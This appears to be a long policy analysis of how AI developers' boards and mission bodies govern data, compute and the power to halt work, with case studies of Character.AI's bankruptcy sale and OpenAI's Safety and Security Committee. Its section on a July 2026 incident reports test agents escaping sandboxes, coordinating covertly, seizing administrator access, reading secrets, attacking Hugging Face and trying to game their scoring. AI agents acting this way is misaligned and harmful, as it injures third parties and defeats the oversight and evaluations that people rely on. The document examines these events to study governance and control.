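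On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. The bidder was one day old, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer confidential. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale would include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would also receive IP addresses and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

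In the signed contract, Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and age checks, but these would lapse when the sale closed. The sale also depended on a court order that let the data move without users' further consent and imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. According to a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

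There was a dispute over what Character.AI had promised its users. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". Yet the chatbot assured users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission.

In 2000 Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell children's details after promising never to do so. Congress later changed the bankruptcy code so that, if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a sale of that data must either comply with the policy or have a judge's approval after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. A board can therefore give users some protection in advance by adopting a policy that clearly forbids such transfers, although a judge may still allow a sale that breaks it.

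Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that the accounts and associated data of users under 18 would not be transferred. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, excluding the chat histories, with a separate bid of $20 million. Both sales still needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, who had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

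The attorneys general had asked to keep children's conversations out of the sale, so their objection probably helped secure the restriction. But the buyer will still receive the models, and Character.AI has disclosed that it trains them on users' interactions. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting a conversation does not remove whatever a model has retained from it.

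The states therefore also asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained information. In 2022, for example, WW International had to destroy any models it had built with personal information collected from young children through its Kurbo programme. A board can lose a model if its company obtained the data improperly.

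A plain nonprofit would have somewhat more protection in bankruptcy. The bankruptcy code lets it transfer property only under the laws that would govern the transfer outside bankruptcy, which gives state attorneys general a firmer basis for objecting. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are business corporations, so this rule would not cover them. Their directors could propose a sale, but they would have to consider creditors' interests, and a judge would make the final decision.

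### Outputs that can train a rival

A company releases some data with every answer its model produces. Other developers can train a model on those answers, a method called distillation, without access to the original weights. In an early case from 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to turn a small Meta model into an assistant called Alpaca.

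Copyright offers little protection for a model's answers, because no human writes them and OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights the company has in them. The terms forbid using the answers to develop competing models, but they bind only people who have agreed to them, not someone who finds the answers published online. The company can also close suspicious accounts or limit how many requests a customer makes. These measures are harder to apply when a partner runs its own copy of the model, because the partner is then best placed to notice a customer collecting answers in bulk.

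### What the mission bodies could do

Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to have a specific right over data. None of the Foundation's six consent rights under the California memorandum mentions data, and the memorandum's examples of resources the company must supply to the Foundation do not include datasets or user records. The Foundation could still argue that it needs a particular dataset, though privacy law would limit what the company could hand over.

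To stop the company from misusing data, the Foundation would have to rely on more general powers. Its consent right over the sale of material assets might cover a sale of all of ChatGPT's user records, but probably wouldn't cover licensing them or using them in a new way within the company. The Safety and Security Committee could step in if poor security exposed users' conversations, or if training data would teach a model to help design a pathogen. If the company decided to train on more of its users' conversations, the Foundation would probably have to persuade or replace the directors.

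Anthropic made a decision of that kind in August 2025. Until then, it had not trained its models on consumers' conversations by default. It began asking users to allow this, with the setting switched on unless they changed it. For those who agreed, it extended storage from 30 days to five years. The trust has no known power to veto such a change. The trustees could have advised against it or taken the drastic step of replacing the directors they had elected.

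## Compute: rented capacity, long contracts and internal allocation

Compute, unlike models and data, cannot be copied. A developer that gives a partner a copy of its model still has the model, but when one team uses time on a cluster, no other team can use that time, and unused time cannot be recovered. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it is physical. Large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can keep people out, and computing power is easy to measure.

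They mainly had public policy in mind, but the same properties could help a board. A director who cannot judge a research programme can still read a table of the chip-hours each project used. But AI developers mostly rent their compute, so the cloud company is the one that can deny access to it. The developer has only a contract, and its board may want a say in which suppliers the developer uses, how much it commits to buy and what it does with the machines.

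### Choosing suppliers

Even when OpenAI's nonprofit board directly controlled the operating company, it could not freely choose the company's compute supplier. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud for several years. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal on new capacity, which normally lets the holder take a contract by matching a rival's offer. It also said it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, so the company needed its supplier's permission to add machines.

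In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to buy compute from other suppliers, but in the same agreement OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, so cutting OpenAI off would put much of Microsoft's expected revenue at risk.

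In February 2026, OpenAI also announced that it would expand an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk that one of them could halt a company's work, as Altman once feared Microsoft could. But moving work between suppliers takes preparation, because engineers must adapt software to each kind of chip. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, although Amazon remains its primary cloud provider. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building the software that assigns work to different chips and clouds. A board worried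 about dependence on one supplier could insist on such software long before any dispute.

Suppliers are also among Anthropic's largest owners. Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent of the company. When Anthropic listed its shares, seven firms bought $26 billion of stock in a separate private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

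These shares carry no general vote, so the suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts. The contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic does warn in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, might put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from what it buys.

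A supplier that owns shares in its customer has a reason to treat that customer well. Amazon, for example, would lose money on its stake in Anthropic if it withheld chips. But the stake also gives Amazon a reason to dislike a long halt on safety grounds, which could reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic and, if it lasted long enough, Anthropic's ability to pay Amazon.

### How much to commit

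Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the October prospectus. A 10 November amendment gave a total of $900.9 billion for purchases and leases, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Part of the total comes from Anthropic Direct, a plan to make the company less dependent on its competitors. Partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment, so even the capacity it describes as its own is largely rented. Forlini puts the equipment rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest.

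*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic must pay its main cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. The table shows these alongside OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft and Amazon.

| Customer | Supplier | Commitment | Period | Supplier's investment in the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | A further $250 billion | Not announced | Roughly 27 percent in October 2025 |
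| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion | Eight years for the added $100 billion | Agreed to invest $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 13.4 percent |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.6 percent |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Bought shares in November 2026 |

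If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. None of the exit terms that Sean describes would let Anthropic cancel a contract on the grounds that its board considered a model dangerous.

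Anthropic's executives have a reasonable case for signing such contracts. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. Anthropic will lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, to make sure it can pay.

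Anthropic has committed to paying billions for compute, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic concludes in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". This pressure can affect its decisions even if everyone at the company remains committed to the mission, because directors who favour a slower and more cautious release will know that delay does not postpone the compute bills.

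The payments will also continue after the people who agreed to them have left. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, which leaves about $449 billion for the years up to 2045. Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms, so the trustees who choose directors in 2035 may have had no part in these contracts. They could appoint a board that wanted a much smaller company, but that board would have to pay, negotiate a release, or break the contracts and face claims for damages.

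Some of the financing adds to the pressure to release models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner says $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the listing. If revenue targets apply to that remainder, a board that withheld a profitable model could lose access to money it needed to rent compute.

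A mission body would have the most influence over a compute contract before the company signed it, but the OpenAI Foundation has no right to approve compute purchases, however large. The California memorandum requires its approval only when material assets are sold, not bought. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's approval to issue most kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors. If Amazon received such stock, the Foundation may have had to approve the shares, but not the $100 billion of cloud services in the same deal. Anthropic's trust has no known veto over compute contracts either.

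### What a halt would cost

Suppose a company owes $10 billion a year for a cluster whether or not it uses it. If the board halts all work there for 90 days, the company will still pay about $2.5 billion for the idle machines, not counting any lost revenue.

The company would have owed the $2.5 billion in rent even without the halt, so adding it to the lost revenue would overstate the loss. The contract makes a halt more expensive because it stops the company from saving the rent. If the cluster normally brings in $4 billion over 90 days, a company that paid by the hour would lose that revenue but save $2.5 billion in rent, for a net loss of $1.5 billion. Under the fixed contract, it loses the full $4 billion.

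Anthropic's bills are much larger. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, or roughly $17 billion for every 90 days. Interest could add to this, because Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for its chips. The loans carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, the debt would grow by about $930 million during a 90-day halt.

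Halting a model's release or training rarely leaves machines idle. A company can keep selling its old model while it withholds a new one. If it stops a training run, it can use the chips for safety tests or to serve customers, and it may also be able to rent them out. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, agreed in 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, so an AI developer with spare machines can evidently find customers for them, even among its competitors.

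In the invented example, if the company moves half of the cluster to work that is worth the full rent on that half, and sublets another quarter at 60 percent of what it pays, it wastes about $0.9 billion over the 90 days instead of $2.5 billion. Software that can move work between chips and clouds, like Anthropic's, makes such savings more likely.

Resale is less dependable in the cases that matter most. The supplier's contract may forbid subletting. If the board halted work because of a danger common to all advanced models, other developers may be stopping too, which would lower the price of spare capacity. If they aren't stopping, the most willing tenant may be a competitor that wants to train the kind of model the board has halted, and a board with a mission might prefer to leave the machines idle.

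A developer with fixed compute contracts can still pause its work. OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation in the summer of 2026 and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. Anthropic could also survive a 90-day pause, though it would be expensive. Sean reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing brought in about $117 billion more. The contracts are a greater obstacle to a halt lasting years, or to a permanent decision to build less.

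### The Cerebras contract

A board's choice of supplier is harder to trust when board members have invested in that supplier. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras Systems, which makes unusually large AI chips that can generate answers quickly. The companies would bring this capacity into service in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion. Claw Times reported that Cerebras gave a figure of more than $20 billion over three years when it filed for a stock market listing in April.

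The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* dates the contract to about two months after the California memorandum. Citing documents from the Musk trial, it says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo have personal stakes in Cerebras. The evidence is stronger for the two executives. American Bazaar reports that Brockman disclosed his stake in court, and Outlook Business reports that court filings listed Cerebras among Altman's investments. The claim about D'Angelo rests on the campaign's account of the trial documents.

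Cerebras is probably a small part of Altman's outside wealth. A court document showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, including about $1.65 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). But a director's smaller investments can still create conflicts of interest that matter, and a $20 billion contract could greatly increase the value of a young chipmaker.

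Altman responded that he stays out of discussions in which he might have a conflict, and called this routine corporate practice. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked what this meant for Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Recusal limited to those steps still allows a conflicted executive to suggest a supplier or take part in early talks. Recusal also works less well when several leaders have the same conflict. If the chief executive and the president both recuse themselves, the people left to negotiate still work for them and may know what they own.

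The stakes that OpenAI's leaders hold in Cerebras do not show that OpenAI overpaid or chose the wrong chips. OpenAI had a plausible commercial reason for the deal, since faster answers make ChatGPT more useful and another supplier makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. It also negotiated warrants for up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares, which become fully available only if OpenAI buys enough from Cerebras. The warrants benefit OpenAI if Cerebras succeeds, but they also reward it for buying more from a supplier in which its leaders have invested.

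The California memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. It also requires OpenAI Group to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of directors the company's own board considers independent. The Foundation would be the natural body to review a deal in which the company's leaders had an interest, but it has no veto over purchases, and D'Angelo sits on both boards. For a review to be convincing, directors without a stake in Cerebras would need to compare its offer with those of other suppliers. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

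### The 20 percent pledge

A company has to divide its compute between training new models, serving customers and research. OpenAI made its best-known promise about this in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years.

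Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures for the team's compute. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

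The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to enforce even if everyone had acted in good faith. "Secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If total compute hypothetically tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and just over 2 percent after two. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so an executive could have provided very little at first and claimed that the rest would come by 2027. That defence is hard to accept because OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

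Only the nonprofit's board had clear power to enforce the pledge. It could have ordered the operating company's managers to reserve a share of each cluster. Sutskever was on the board until November 2023, so at least one director could have known what the team was receiving. After he lost his seat, the board would have had to rely on managers' reports or ask for the records itself. There is no public sign that it intervened.

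Outsiders had much weaker claims. OpenAI made the pledge in a public announcement, not in a contract with the researchers or with a donor funding the work. A state attorney general could have asked whether the nonprofit was neglecting its purpose, but would have struggled to argue that charity law required a particular allocation of chips. The researchers could press OpenAI to keep its word only by protesting or resigning.

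This failure is striking because compute is the easiest of the three assets to count. A board can learn whether a team used 20 percent of a cluster or 2 percent without understanding alignment research. It needs a definition of the total, regular figures from someone who does not report to the managers who allocate the compute, and a willingness to object.

The Foundation has less direct power over how compute is allocated than the earlier board had, because OpenAI Group's directors may divide it as they see fit. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee might demand more research before a model's release if it concluded that the model was unsafe because too little research had gone into it. It is unclear whether the committee could set a standing share of compute for safety work.

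The Foundation could instead try to claim compute for its own research. Under its planned Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must supply the "resources" that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. Compute is not among the examples in the California Attorney General's memorandum, nor is it in the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of what the Foundation may use.

The wording still favours the Foundation. The California list opens with "including but not limited to", and it covers AI models, which are useless without machines to run them. The right to use a model must therefore include some compute. Research into controlling advanced AI also falls well within the Foundation's mission, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the company disputes what the Foundation reasonably needs.

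The word "reasonably" matters more as the request grows. The company can share a research paper with the Foundation at almost no cost, but every chip-hour it gives away is one it cannot sell or use for training. A request for a few thousand chips to test a new model would be modest, but giving up a fifth of its compute would cost the company billions of dollars a year, and its directors could argue that a support agreement cannot reasonably require that much. The Foundation would also need people to use the machines, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

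The Foundation could also sell some of its shares to rent a cluster elsewhere. Its board would then decide what to run there, without justifying each request to the company. But the Foundation would gain no control over the company's machines.

### Nonprofits that depend on grants

Plain nonprofits rarely face minimum payments to a cloud company, because much of their compute comes from grants and gifts, so stopping a project usually costs them little. Their problem is getting enough compute, and providers often give it for a particular purpose.

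The Allen Institute for AI has relied mainly on money from its founder, Paul Allen, and his estate. In August 2025 it also won $152 million of support, $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, for a five-year project to build open AI models for scientific research. This is a very large award for academic research, but it would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

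The award also limits what the institute's board can decide. It is meant to give scientists fully open models, so the directors could not simply move the money to a different programme. If they judged one of the models too dangerous to publish, they would not owe a cloud company for unused machines, but they might have to explain to both funders why they were withholding what the project had promised.

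EleutherAI started with no money for large clusters and depended on companies to lend it theirs. Google's programme for researchers supplied the chips for GPT-J, a language model that EleutherAI's volunteers released in 2021. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the 96 Nvidia processors used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model released the following year. Stability AI later supplied compute as well, and was among the donors when EleutherAI set up a formal nonprofit in 2023. A lender can influence what the nonprofit builds without a seat on the board, because it can decline to support the next model. EleutherAI reduced that risk by finding several lenders, much as a larger developer spreads its work over several clouds.

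LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. None of these donors has a cloud business to promote. The money had to pay for researchers as well as compute, and it is enough to develop methods and test them on small models. To test these methods on systems as large as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, LawZero would need far more compute from a government, a company or new donors, and its board would have to decide which of their conditions to accept.

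## The power to halt work, and the knowledge needed to use it

Even a board that can afford to leave machines idle needs the authority to stop them and enough information to know when it should. Of the two large hybrids, only OpenAI gives the body responsible for its mission explicit authority to halt work, through the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September the board removed Altman from the committee and gave it authority to delay releases. The board also made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The committee stayed with the nonprofit when the company became OpenAI Group.

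### What OpenAI agreed to

Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum cover the committee and the rules for safety decisions.

Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", so the rule is much stricter than the usual balancing duty in a PBC. It is also hard to enforce, because directors who want to release a profitable model can usually find a reason connected to the mission, such as the need to stay ahead of less careful developers.

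Under paragraph 9, a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If the company acted without that approval, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract as well as replace directors.

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter, as chair, the right to attend meetings of the company's board and its committees. He can also see the board's regular information and anything else it receives about AI safety and security. This right to information depends on what the executives tell the directors, so if they don't tell them about a problem, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it.

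Paragraph 11 lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when a model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model could do severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Training, internal use and compute

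The memorandum clearly covers the release of a model. Its wording is less clear about everything that happens before then.

| Activity | Wording that supports the committee | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Paragraph 11 names it | None |
| Training or testing a model | The committee oversees safety practices in "model development" | Paragraph 11 mentions halting only releases |
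| Using a model inside the company | The committee also oversees "deployment" | The word may mean only use by customers |
| Allocating compute | None directly | The committee would have to treat it as a way to reduce a risk |

The company could argue for a narrow reading. Paragraph 9 describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the publicly known practice was to review models before release. It could also argue that stopping a training run is more drastic than delaying a release, and so goes beyond what paragraph 11 allows.

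The broader reading is more convincing, because "development" would mean little if it did not include training and testing. But even on that reading, the committee's control over compute is mostly a power to stop work. It could order the company to stop a dangerous training run on a cluster, but the company would then decide what to run there instead.

The answer may be in documents that OpenAI has not published, including the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, and the contract containing the approval right. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract to the attorney general, so the state can check its wording even though the public cannot. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the consent and the relevant parts of the contract, and to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

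### The committee's record

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit side of OpenAI has changed what the company does, and it partly answers Robert Weissman's charge that the nonprofit's control is illusory. It also shows that the committee does not always need to issue a formal order to delay a release. It can ask for more data, if the company cannot release a model until the committee finishes its review.

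The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee has had the authority to delay releases since September 2024, so both formal requests may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance may mean that executives fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee never asked for anything expensive. A long halt to a model that the company needed for revenue would better test whether executives accept that authority.

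Kolter's examples were also all delays to model releases. The most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed happened during an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated environment with no internet access, but agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and datasets.

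The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 26 May | Exchanged messages through an internal software service during training, and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Investigated an alert, but advised that there was no need to stop the test |
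| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July | Did not notice the attack |
| 16 and 17 July | | Learned from Hugging Face's public statement that someone had attacked it, and asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | Began investigating after a new alert |
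| 20 and 21 July | | Connected the agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and had copied four of its private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they had read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

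The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked so that they could cheat on it.

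The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did between those dates, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes mostly from the company.

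### What a board could have stopped

A board cannot direct machines if managers do not see how those machines are being used. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the attack while it was happening, so Kolter would not have learned of it even from a complete and honest briefing, or by using his right to attend every meeting of the company's board.

This goes beyond the problem that Aghion and Tirole described, because in their model nothing happens if neither the board nor the managers are informed. At OpenAI, the agents kept working even though neither side was informed. For part of July, the agents were in practice among those who could run things on some of OpenAI's machines.

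The warning signs before July were a different problem, because some employees had seen them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

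If a rule had required staff to report any escape from a test environment to the committee, Kolter might have learned of one about six weeks before the attack. He might also have understood it better than most directors, since he researches the security of AI models. But an important warning is easier to recognise afterwards than when it arrives among many false alarms.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July was the committee's clearest opportunity to intervene. Staff had just found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to an internal service, and they had to decide whether the repairs were good enough. This was surely a safety and security decision in the ordinary sense, but whether it needed the committee's approval depends on the unpublished contract. Requiring approval for every such decision would be unworkable, because a large developer makes many each day and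 the committee's members have other jobs.

Not For Private Gain considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee played any part in the events before it. OpenAI's statements describe the committee's role afterwards. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. A week later it promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its safety leaders.

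Stopping the model also took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running and shut that down too. A committee that ordered a halt would have the same difficulty making sure every version had stopped, and would depend on the company's staff to tell it when the halt was complete.

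OpenAI has since tried to make it easier to detect problems and stop work. Before the incident, it had automated systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

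These rules are an improvement, but they mainly give the company's own staff the power to stop work. In describing them, OpenAI says the committee provides "independent Board-level oversight" but gives it no specific role in an emergency. That may be sensible for the first half hour, when a part-time committee would be too slow. The decision to restart is less urgent, and the committee could reasonably take part in it.

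OpenAI faced such a decision in August. It had paused some training, partly because of the incident and partly because its next model, Astra, might be unusually capable at cyberattacks. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold. Not For Private Gain's account of the restart two days later mentions no decision by the committee. If the committee approved the restart, OpenAI could easily show that the committee's authority extends to training by publishing that fact.

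OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to ensure that suitable safeguards were in place before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was instead devising them as it went along, and that it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework still does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The power to overrule the thresholds is most valuable when they are out of date, but the committee then has to judge the risk without a settled standard.

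### Who works for the committee

The main criticism in the Not For Private Gain report of September 2026, by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, is that the committee consists entirely of part-time board members and has no known staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

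Bret Taylor's testimony supports their concern. In one answer, he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and "not a research organization", and said the company "ensures safety". The Foundation can reasonably leave research to the company, whose laboratories it could never match, but overseeing that research takes people who can read the results, notice what is missing and ask for more. The Foundation has not said who does this for the committee.

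Directors on an ordinary company's audit committee also work part-time, but they can rely on accountants whose job is to check the managers' figures. Kolter's committee may have similar help that it has not disclosed. The Foundation could also borrow engineers from OpenAI Group. They would know the company's systems well, but they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they would later return to.

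Without its own staff, the committee depends heavily on the company's safety teams, which have been unsettled. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

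Employees can also go to the committee directly. OpenAI's board built its case against Altman in 2023 largely on what insiders told it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, now fear that insiders may stop coming forward. A week after losing their jobs, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the committee and two other bodies, that the dismissals and the way OpenAI had communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

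Two of the three dismissed employees had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. They have a personal interest in how people see their dismissal, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Their warning matters even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, because a committee without staff loses much of its independent information if employees believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could lose their jobs for speaking openly.

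OpenAI strengthened the committee on 9 September by adding Paul Christiano, who also joined the Foundation's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, so the committee has a second member who can watch the company's directors at work without owing duties to its stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation said at the time that the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", a broader role than Taylor's testimony suggested.

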